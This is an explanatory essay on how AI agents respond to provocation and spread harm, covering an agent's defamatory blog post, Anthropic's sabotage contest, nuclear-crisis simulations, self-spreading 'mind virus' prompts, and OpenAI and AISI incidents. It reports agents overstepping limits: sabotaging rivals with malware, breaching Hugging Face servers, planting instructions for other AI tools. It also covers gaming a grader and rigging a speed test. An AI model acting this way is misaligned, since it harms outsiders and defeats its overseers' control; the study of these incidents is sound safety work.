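OpenClaw keeps a description of each agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which the agent can rewrite. MJ Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God". It included instructions not to stand down when it was right, not to let humans or other AIs intimidate it, and not to be an "asshole". Nothing in the file mentioned attacking anyone, and Shambaugh saw no sign of a jailbreak. Some of the misspelt lines look as if a person wrote them, but the agent may have added others, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared.

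Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the article without instructions or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. His best evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours in. It also produced two long articles faster than a person could have researched and written them.

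This makes it very unlikely that a person typed the articles, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the operator sent a one-line order. The operator could message the agent at any time, the private messages are not public, and anyone who had ordered a defamatory article would have good reason to deny it.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. The researchers ran six OpenClaw agents at about the same time and found that they very rarely started anything on their own. The agents kept asking their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told one to act autonomously. Part of the reason was that scheduled tasks often failed to run, but the agents showed no more initiative after the researchers fixed this.

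MJ Rathbun needed less initiative than this comparison suggests. Its operator had told it to check for replies, answer them without asking and write about its work. Replying to the rejection and blogging about it both fell within those instructions. According to the operator, nobody had asked it to turn the reply into an attack on a person. The most likely explanation is therefore close to Shambaugh's, that a combative personality file and a careless operator left the agent free to do this.

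Shambaugh thinks the agent's exact degree of autonomy matters little to the rest of us, because either way anyone can now produce a personal attack easily and without being traced. He is right as far as the person under attack is concerned, but the difference matters for prevention. If the operator ordered the article, a person used a new tool to escalate deliberately, and the threat of a lawsuit might have deterred them. If nobody ordered it, the escalation was accidental, and that threat could have helped only by making the operator more careful beforehand.

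404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports a similar case, in which volunteer editors banned an agent named Tom and it then published several blog posts complaining about them. Tom objected that the editors had questioned whether it was "real enough" to have chosen its own topics. Tom and MJ Rathbun both had blogs, and MJ Rathbun also had orders to use its blog. An agent that controls payments or deliveries would have other ways to respond.

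### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents could stop others' work, not just damage a reputation as a blog post can. The company designed the experiment after noticing similar behaviour in real use.

Each run involved three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. Each copy had instructions to translate the same program, on a fourth machine, from Python into a different programming language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, the copies had no information about one another. The researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

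An agent kept installing its version of the program, only to find somebody else's running soon afterwards. A system fault or a colleague with different instructions could have explained this, but all the models Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose.

They then began to sabotage each other while guarding their own work. Agents wrote programs that repeatedly found and shut down a rival's processes, and some disabled the others' user accounts. They deployed increasingly aggressive malicious code, including code that copied itself and code disguised as another agent's. One agent planned to make its version look like a rival's so that the rival's guard program would leave it alone.

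This is much like the spiral that Jervis described, since every measure an agent took to protect its own work destroyed someone else's. The suspicion of sabotage was mistaken at first but soon became accurate. Even without the suspicion, the three sets of orders could not all succeed, so the agents needed a way to decide whose version would stay.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by how they ended. In some, one agent won by force, usually by cutting off the others' access to the machine. In a second group, all but one agent gave up. A third group ended in a truce that all three agents accepted, and the rest never reached a settlement.

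The results differed greatly between models. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its 120 episodes. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or, in dozens of cases, were still unresolved when the four hours ran out. Anthropic attributes this to the two older models repeatedly failing to consider what the others might be trying to do.

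The agents that made peace usually did so by leaving messages in files that the others would read, explaining their orders and apologising for the sabotage. They also removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly".

The 98 per cent figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some of these episodes one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic notes that its more capable models can also take forceful action more quickly. If the fourth machine had been running a real company's website, customers might have lost access to the site before any agent apologised.

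In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents made a truce by agreeing to test the speed of their versions and keep only the fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. When it won, the other two gave up the tasks their users had set them. This was better than sabotage, but two users would have lost a contest they had never agreed to enter. If two companies' agents settled a dispute over timber this way, both companies might be unhappy with the bargain.

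Anthropic also found that some of its models trusted a plausible liar too much. In a separate test, an agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions using reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but it could have caught the liar by comparing reports. At higher rates of lying, the share of correct decisions fell to about 62 per cent for the Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. An attacker could exploit both this misplaced trust and the tendency of some models to suspect colleagues who merely got in the way.

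Anthropic tested only its own models in this experiment, and copies of one model tend to behave alike, which may make it easier for them to start a fight or to end one. A cautious operator would also not have given the agents enough access to lock each other out. Still, this is the closest controlled test of what the timber merchant's sales agent would face: repeated interference, for no visible reason, from a party authorized to use the system.

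### An agent that disabled its own email

In the study by Shapira and colleagues, twenty researchers did set out to cause trouble during two weeks with the six agents. The organisers encouraged the researchers to impersonate people, manipulate the agents and try to break them. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, lasting memories and the power to run commands on their own machines.

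The first of the study's eleven main cases is about a disproportionate response. In a conflict over keeping some information confidential, an agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email program altogether. The agent lost its means of communication and did not properly check whether the sensitive information was gone.

The agent's response was excessive, but the agent directed it at its own equipment and mainly harmed the owner who relied on it. An attacker may therefore be able to argue an agent into silencing itself. The researchers judge that their agents could carry out limited tasks alone but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when they should defer to their owner. In this case, waiting for the owner would have been better than anything the agent could do alone.

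The study was designed to find weaknesses, and a single failure was enough to make a case, so it doesn't show how often agents overreact. The agents also passed some of the tests. One refused to help with forged emails, for example, and one rejected an attempt at manipulation. The attackers were colleagues who had permission to attack, so the study also doesn't show what would have happened if an agent had responded excessively to an angry stranger.

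### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also asked language models to play national leaders in simulations, where the choices are far more violent but have no real consequences. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) mentions two early examples. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario.

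Payne, of King's College London, ran 21 games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash to see how a longer crisis would develop. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The two sides were invented nuclear powers resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

Each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the other side's next move. It then announced its intended action and privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Both sides moved at the same time.

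Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the area of the fighting, in 95 per cent of the games. Eight of the 30 actions involved a concession, even if only a symbolic one, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of all choices.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Most extreme action it chose |
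|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Threat to destroy cities |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Final warning before an all-out attack |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | All-out nuclear attack |

*The games won leave out the three in which a model played itself.*

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. In one game it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". This resembles Schelling's worry about haste, except that the model had as much time to think within each turn as it did without a deadline. Waiting was no longer safe because whoever was behind at the end would lose. Payne says he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario,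 because the scenarios with deadlines also included some of the most frightening ones.

One of these scenarios recreated Schelling's fear of surprise attack almost exactly. Both leaders were told that the enemy was preparing to strike and that whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation". In one game, Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. In another, Claude noticed that its intelligence had "significant gaps", so it began by pulling its forces back and looking for better evidence. It eventually won.

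Payne also built accidents into the game. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the computer had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. Schelling had advised governments to tell the other side about an accident and ask it to wait, and the models could have done this in their public statements. Payne quotes several that instead considered how to exploit the confusion. After one accident, GPT-5.2 noted that its opponent might now think it unpredictable, and saw this as an opportunity.

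Accidents also caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks. Each time, it had chosen a less extreme action, and the computer raised it to the maximum. Several of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, although the main text explains that it did not. An opponent who sees only the explosion, without the researcher's complete records, will probably also describe an accident as a choice.

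Only 27 per cent of 285 explicit threats ("if you do this, I will do that") led the other side to de-escalate on the next turn. The models also misread each other. For example, Claude often went further than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control when it seems to have been a strategy.

### What role-play can and cannot show

The rules of Payne's game explain part of this violence. In each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side with enough territory won the game. A model that made a concession while its opponent pressed on would usually lose territory. The instructions also encouraged escalation. One scenario included a warning that backing down would cause allies to desert, and another included the statement that "all options must be considered". None of the models surrendered, which isn't very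 surprising given these rules and instructions.

The instructions also made one leader cautious and worried about looking weak, and the other cunning, dramatic and unpredictable. When Claude played the unpredictable leader, it wrote about its "unpredictable reputation". Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. That is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how any of them would behave without an assigned role.

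Payne's 21 games are useful for comparing models. Because the rules stayed the same, the games show that different models can respond to the same provocation in very different ways, and that a model that seems restrained may not stay restrained when the situation changes. But the games can't be used to estimate how often a purchasing agent will overreact to a cancelled order, since a model that launches missiles in a story need not be dangerous outside it. Payne also says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and he expected newer versions to replace all three models soon.

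An agent's behaviour still matters even when the agent is only playing a part. MJ Rathbun was playing a part too, one set out in its personality file. Shambaugh compares this to a burglary, where the victim doesn't care whether the burglar is a career criminal or just trying out crime. The missiles in Payne's simulation were only words, but an agent with a blog can publish its words, and one with access to a bank account can act on them.

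The evidence is therefore weakest on real conflicts, where it would be most useful. The MJ Rathbun incident had a real target, but it is a single case and most of the records are missing. Anthropic ran its contest 120 times and could observe everything that happened, using machines that nobody depended on.

### What "retaliation" means for a program

A person retaliates when he harms someone for what they did to him, and he may do so even if he gains nothing. The agents' actions have simpler explanations than retaliation.

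One explanation is that the agents were pursuing a goal and something blocked it. This fits Anthropic's contest well, because an agent that shut down a rival's program was clearing the way for its own, and would have had the same reason to remove a fault in the machine. It fits the matplotlib incident less well, because publicly insulting the person who makes a decision is a bad way to change it. Shambaugh nevertheless believes that the article was an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, which would mean that it too served a goal.

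Imitation better explains the form of that article. Language models learn from human writing, including many online posts in which programmers denounce each other. The agent's posts followed a familiar course, from an accusation and speculation about motives to lessons learned and then an apology. Its personality file had already described a character who doesn't back down. Payne suggests a similar explanation for his own results, that the models had probably absorbed Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

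These two explanations can both be true. A blocked goal may prompt an agent to respond, and the response may follow patterns in human writing. This would explain why two agents that had lost a place to contribute both wrote indignant blog posts.

The third possibility is that an agent holds something like a grudge. Some of Shambaugh's readers thought that MJ Rathbun was a conscious being with hurt feelings. Shapira and colleagues make no claims about their agents' inner experience. But a grudge ought to show in behaviour, for example as harm that continues after it stops being useful. The evidence is against this. MJ Rathbun apologised and attacked nobody else, and many of Anthropic's agents removed their own malicious code after agreeing on a truce.

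The closest thing to a grudge in these studies is retaliation to protect a reputation. In one of Payne's games, Claude recognised that it was caught in a dangerous spiral but escalated anyway, because otherwise "every rival worldwide" would see that pressure worked. People often punish for this reason. But the scenario's instructions had told Claude that other powers were watching, which may have prompted this reasoning. A model's stated reasons are also an uncertain guide to what it will do. GPT-5.2, for example, often wrote that its restraint was failing but continued to hold back.

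Researchers could help separate these explanations by repeating Anthropic's contest and cancelling one agent's task halfway through, while leaving it able to harm the others. If the agent was only pursuing its goal, the sabotage should stop. They could also keep the task and change the agent's personality file, to see how much of the hostility came from the character. If sabotage continued after the task was cancelled, whatever the character, it would be much harder to attribute to either the goal or the character.

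The cause matters most to operators. If blocked goals cause the trouble, an operator can tell the agent what to do when it gets stuck, and if imitation causes it, a calmer personality file may help. The target usually can't tell which it was, and may not know that a program is involved. Shambaugh had worked out that MJ Rathbun was an agent, so he didn't think that an obsessive stranger might want to hurt him. Someone who thought a human stalker had written the same article might have called the police or gone looking for the author.

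## How one hijacked agent can affect many others

In the timber dispute, the attacker controls only the purchasing agent he hijacked. But the sales agent warns other merchants' agents, and they act on the warning, so the harm reaches merchants he has never heard of. Harm can also spread through a file or calendar that many agents read. Copies of one model can all make the same mistake even if they never communicate.

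Researchers have produced each kind of spread in experiments. In two real incidents in July 2026, at OpenAI and at Britain's AI Security Institute, agents also picked up methods or accounts from other agents and used them against outsiders. These incidents are evidence about how trouble spreads between agents, but they don't show how agents respond to provocation, because no hostile person started either one.

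### Messages, shared surroundings and identical models

Agents that work in a team read each other's messages, which may contain false reports or harmful instructions. Most companies let outsiders contact only a few of their agents. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Viruses* that an attacker who wants to influence the others needs something that these few will pass on. The furniture maker's agent that reads suppliers' emails may be unable to pay anyone, but it may be able to write to an agent that can.

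Agents can also affect each other through their shared environment. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites a company's central code repository and a very popular website as examples. If ten firms' purchasing agents consult the same delivery calendar, an attacker who tampers with it once may affect all ten agents.

Anything an agent leaves in a shared place can outlast the agent. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) compares this to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria pass to each other, sometimes across species, and that help antibiotic resistance spread. Similarly, an agent can learn a trick from a file written by an agent built on a quite different model. Shutting down a rogue agent is therefore not enough, and the paper recommends tracking everything the agent has created and putting it out of other agents' reach.

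Identical models can fail together even if they never communicate. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model at the same moment and asked them to build a game, 18 gave their branch, a separate working version of the code, the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone does badly if they all do it. The agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time.

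These coincidences matter more when the agents share something scarce. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. Each began requesting a slot up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. The effect was much like that of an attack, though no agent was attacking the system.

Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be copies of Claude, but it still expects them to behave much more alike than people would. If a dozen merchants use sales agents built on one model, and each agent sees the same odd pattern of cancellations, the agents may all drop the furniture maker within a minute. He would probably take this for an organised boycott. Blocking messages between the agents would not prevent this, because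 they would be acting alike without communicating.

### A simple model of contagion

Epidemiologists have a very simple model for infections that people can catch more than once, and it also gives a rough picture of spread between agents. Let *i* be the share of agents that are affected, β the rate at which an affected agent affects others, and γ the rate at which people detect and repair affected agents. Then

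di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

The first term is the rate at which agents are newly affected. It is small when few agents are affected, because few can spread the problem, and when nearly all are affected, because few unaffected agents remain. The second term is the rate at which affected agents are repaired.

Suppose β is 0.5 per hour and γ is 0.1 per hour, so that an affected agent goes ten hours on average before someone repairs it. While *i* is small, the affected share grows at about β − γ = 0.4 per hour, so it doubles every 1.7 hours. It levels off at 1 − γ/β, or 80 per cent, where new cases and repairs balance. In a population of 1,000 agents, the number affected rises from 1 to 10 after about 6 hours, 400 after 17 hours and 760 after a day.

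Now suppose that people work faster and γ is 0.6. Repairs then outpace new cases from the start, and the trouble dies out.

| Repair rate γ (per hour) | Average time to repair | Early course | Share affected in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 hours | Doubles every 1.7 hours | 80% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 hours | Doubles every 6.9 hours | 20% |
| 0.6 | 1 hour 40 minutes | Halves every 6.9 hours | None |

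*In every row, β is 0.5 per hour.*

Early in the spread, the ratio β/γ is the average number of others that one affected agent affects before someone repairs it. This ratio is 5 with the slow repairs and about 0.8 with the fast ones. An operator needs to keep it below one, but doesn't have to prevent every transmission. In this example, that means repairing agents in less than two hours on average, counted from when the trouble reaches them, not from when somebody notices it.

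Several of the model's assumptions fail for real agents:

- The model treats every agent as equally likely to affect every other. In practice some agents give orders to hundreds, and others can reach only one.
- β stays constant in the model, but agents can improve a method as they pass it on, and one note in a shared file can reach every agent that opens it.
- People in the model repair agents one by one at a steady rate. A real operator may repair none for a week, because nobody has noticed, and then switch off thousands in a minute.
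- A repaired agent in the model is as vulnerable as it was before. A real operator may fix the weakness in every copy at once, or may restart an agent that then reads the same harmful note.
- All spread in the model comes from contact, so it leaves out identical agents that fail together.

Chance also matters when only one agent is affected. Even with β at 0.5 and γ at 0.1, there is about a one in five chance that someone repairs the first agent before it affects any others or that the outbreak dies out soon afterwards. The model shows why fast detection matters so much, but it can't forecast how far a particular outbreak will spread.

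### From self-spreading prompts to "mind viruses"

Research on prompts that spread themselves goes back at least to 2024, when Lee and Tiwari studied prompt injections that copy themselves from agent to agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe several early versions. Some relied on a shared memory that stored incoming text and images word for word, so the memory system copied the prompt without any model having to follow its instructions. Others used strings of characters that made a model repeat them. These strings spread well but left the agent unable to do anything else, which limited what an attacker could do with it.

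Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether an idea could spread by persuasion through ordinary messages. They set six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them a belief and a drive to spread it. This agent could only send direct messages. The beliefs ranged from a deep concern for whales to the view that AI systems should dominate humans. The researchers had another model rewrite the first agent's instructions over many rounds and kept the versions that spread best.

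Each agent kept a memory file, and the researchers counted an agent as infected only if its file clearly advocated the belief at the end of the run. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, the first agent asked the others what insight they had last dragged up from the deep. Many of them soon supported the cause, and the team started a "cetacean acoustic preservation project" unrelated to its assignment.

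Harmful beliefs spread less well. The belief in AI supremacy caught on among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were immune. The idea also spread little when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to pass it on to the rest. Agents with no task of their own were more susceptible. Adding a short warning about such ideas to agents' instructions made them almost completely immune.

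The researchers conclude that the danger is real but limited at present, and Anderson reads their results as showing that it is currently easy to mitigate. He adds that it may be hard to simulate the ideas that would arise and spread in a real population of agents. Any operator could easily add the warning today. But it worked against the kind of message it described, and an attacker's message might look like a routine work request instead. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) is less reassuring, since harmful goals in that study passed to later agents through stored notes even when researchers audited or blocked the agents' memory.

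Agents can also adopt a majority's position without being given a persuasive argument for it. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes agents that behaved well when questioned alone but adopted bad positions as a group under pressure to conform, and kept them after the manipulation stopped. In the simple contagion model, by contrast, a group always recovers if people repair agents fast enough. The paper also reports that invented opinions from imaginary peers can be enough to sway a single agent, so an attacker might not need to control a majority.

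### How OpenAI's agents found each other

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a secret code. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each sealed off from the internet and from the others. But they all installed software from the same internal server, where they could leave traces that other agents could read.

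OpenAI's own technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both describe what happened next. METR is a group that evaluates AI systems. For its investigation, two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse records from about 1,300 agents, because many of the records were millions of words long. They warn that this probably introduced errors they didn't catch.

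Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible. According to OpenAI, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

Agents had been leaving notes on the software server since May, when one that was missing a file asked others to upload it. On 27 June OpenAI's security staff traced an alert to agents using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for incidents had not understood that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

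By the next day agents had set up new boards. The main one began when an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Within three hours 53 agents had posted there, and within six hours 76 had. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

This growth does not fit a constant β. The number of agents posting doubled about every half hour at first, then rose by less than half in the next three hours. It climbed again when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. One likely reason is that agents mostly found the board while looking for a way around a task they could not do, so the number joining depended on how many were stuck.

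Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret code for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check how they had obtained the code. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have passed by just submitting the code. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the grader they expected. Nobody had planted this false belief, but it spread through the board as easily as the useful discoveries did.

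### The attack on Hugging Face

Some agents hoped to learn more about the grader from Hugging Face, which hosts datasets as well as models. On 10 July one of them found 14 working sets of Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to disclose private data. A second agent reproduced the method and shared it, and the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 to over 90 per cent.

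In total, about 700 agents joined. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private stores of code. They went from having access to one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Many of the agents recognised that this was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical. One reasoned that it was out of scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Such doubts rarely changed what an agent did. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

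Imitation was probably not the main reason agents joined, though. METR had an AI system sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and each agent could have more than one reason.

| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
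| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Help peers or the group | 21 |

*METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.*

Their peers' example seems to have helped agents set aside their doubts once they had a reason to attack. Similarly, Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that did may have been unusually easy to influence. The 90 per cent figure also covers only agents that had been on the board for some hours. The 1,200 agents that ever used the board were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands OpenAI launched. A fair test of the board's influence would give the same impossible tasks to agents with and without access to it.

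This case involved all three kinds of spread. The agents sent each other messages, the messages went through a shared server, and about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The agents often understood each other's notes even when the investigators struggled with how terse they were, perhaps because the writer and the reader were the same model working on similar problems.

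Some agents had more influence than others. A single coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. When METR picked 30 agents at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with that coordinator. It had other agents recruit agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets to run experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own chances of passing. Removing an agent like this early would probably have had more effect than removing an average one.

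The agents also used the board to restrain one another. One asked the others whether to email a researcher for access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when another vetoed it as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people. When an agent disappeared after a risky experiment on its own machine, others posted warnings not to repeat the experiment. These norms governed how the agents carried out the attack but did not lead them to call it off.

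For most of this time, anyone who could write to the board could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unintended action. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A hijacked agent could have impersonated a coordinator on purpose and sent orders to hundreds of agents that were used to taking them.

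### How the companies stopped it

Early on 12 July, many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why. Hugging Face had spotted the intrusion with monitoring software that uses a language model to pick out real threats from routine security alerts, and it shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days. The company first tried commercial models, but they refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an open model on its own computers instead.

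At that point neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents they were. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its own systems, and the next day it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with the attack. OpenAI stopped the tests, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and on 25 July halted all work with the experimental model.

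Also on 19 July, agents built on a different internal model found key material that the earlier agents had left on the software server and used it to regain administrator access. The material still worked, although Hugging Face had expelled the agents six days earlier and most of the attack's coordinators had stopped running before that. *Interactive Alignment* describes this danger in its comparison to plasmids.

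In the contagion model, OpenAI's γ was close to zero for eleven days and then became very large. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made that judgment in hindsight, and it had already received alerts in June and July without recognising what they meant.

OpenAI had also switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. In preliminary experiments afterwards, adding the instructions and software it uses in its products cut the models' tendency to break into other systems during the test more than 100-fold. An ordinary purchasing agent is therefore much less likely to behave this way. But a company that runs very many agents may still see this behaviour occasionally, and a single agent can leave a note that others can use.

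OpenAI describes the agents' actions as unintended. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The agents began with a task they could not do, and nobody had hijacked the first agent or provoked any of the others.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

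A smaller incident later that month had a similar cause. The AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, with open internet access and some of the developers' safeguards switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents went beyond their task in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent, the one that invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

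That agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. AISI had isolated the agents from its other internal systems, but they could all reach the same public website, so one run could leave notes there for another. The agent also planted instructions where it reasoned that other people's AI tools might read and follow them. AISI found no evidence that any of the agents' actions caused real-world harm, and says the most serious attempts failed.

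AISI's security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. However, the agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July, so they had already had three days in which to leave things for others to find.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond its task. This mistake cannot fully explain the misbehavior, because agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had what they needed. No outsider had attacked or deceived the agents in either case. AISI cannot yet say how well the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

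A hostile person could start the same process without waiting for an agent to get stuck, by writing the first note or hijacking an agent to write it. Neither incident shows how many agents would follow such a note. OpenAI's agents trusted messages from other agents working on the same problem. An outsider's message might have seemed less useful to them, but they had no reliable way to tell that it came from an outsider.

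## Finding out who was behind an act

The timber merchant knows whose name was on the cancelled orders but still blames the wrong party. *Attribution* means working out who carried out an act, who directed it and on whose behalf. When someone throws a brick at a delivery robot, one person usually fills all three roles. When an agent does harm, there may be several parties between the damage and the person who wanted it, and retaliation can hit any of them.

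### Four separate questions

The merchant needs to know which system sent the orders, who operates it, whether somebody hijacked it, and whether anyone directed the hijacker. Suppose the outsider acted alone. The table shows who suffers if the merchant gets one of the answers wrong.

| Question | True answer | Possible mistake | Who suffers from the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system acted? | The furniture maker's purchasing agent | Any agent built on the same model | Every customer whose agent uses that model |
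| Who operates it? | The furniture maker | The software company that sold the agent | A firm with no say over the orders |
| Had anyone hijacked it? | Yes, through the delivery calendar | No | The furniture maker, which is also a victim |
| Did anyone direct the hijacker? | No | A rival timber merchant paid him | An innocent competitor |

A model's name is poor evidence of which system acted, because several agents can run on the same model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of two agents from the same release, whose model weights have the same hash, a short code that identifies the weights. If a furniture maker mistook a thief with copied keys for its real agent, it would switch off a healthy agent while the thief went on ordering timber.

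*How to Count AIs* (2026) uses the term *thin identity* for the link between an AI's actions and the humans behind it. Without this link, nobody can judge whether a person was negligent. Operators have little reason to provide it, since other things being equal they would prefer their agents' actions to be hard to trace. The operator of MJ Rathbun, for instance, came forward only anonymously.

Mistakes can also let the guilty go free. If the furniture maker had cancelled the orders on purpose and blamed a hacker, a merchant fooled by the story would keep supplying a saboteur. If a rival had paid the hijacker and everyone assumed he had acted alone, the rival could hire another hijacker.

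An AI agent's actions are hard to trace partly because no single party holds all the evidence. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the service under attack can see the source accounts and network traffic, but these don't identify the company that supplies the model, or the session and account behind the agent. Hugging Face was in this position in July 2026, when it expelled OpenAI's agents without knowing whose they were. Human hackers are hard to trace for similar reasons, as American officials found in 1998.

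### Solar Sunrise, 1998

In February 1998, someone broke into unclassified computers at American military bases, from Andrews Air Force Base near Washington to a Marine Corps base in Okinawa. Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise. The National Security Archive (2023), which has published declassified files on the case, dates the intrusions to between 1 and 26 February. By the 25th, the FBI knew of at least 11 compromised military systems.

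The United States was then preparing for possible military action against Iraq, which had barred weapons inspectors from several sites. About 2,000 marines and a third aircraft carrier were on their way to the Persian Gulf. Investigators traced the intruders through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few internet gateways into Iraq.

The intruders reached no classified records, but they got into logistics, administration and accounting systems. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told the Senate that the military depended on these systems to deploy its forces. An Iraqi attempt to disrupt the deployment might have looked much the same. The FBI's *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), an 18 February memo to all field offices, mentions "major concerns" about the scale and timing of the intrusions.

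The search was slow because the intruders had gone through other people's machines and legal restrictions delayed parts of the investigation. Harvard University handed over system records on 13 February. A civilian whose computer the intruders had used agreed to stop the machine from deleting old logs. After about three weeks, investigators identified two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, and an older Israeli teenager, Ehud Tenenbaum, who had been guiding them. The two Californians later pleaded guilty, according to The IT Law Wiki.

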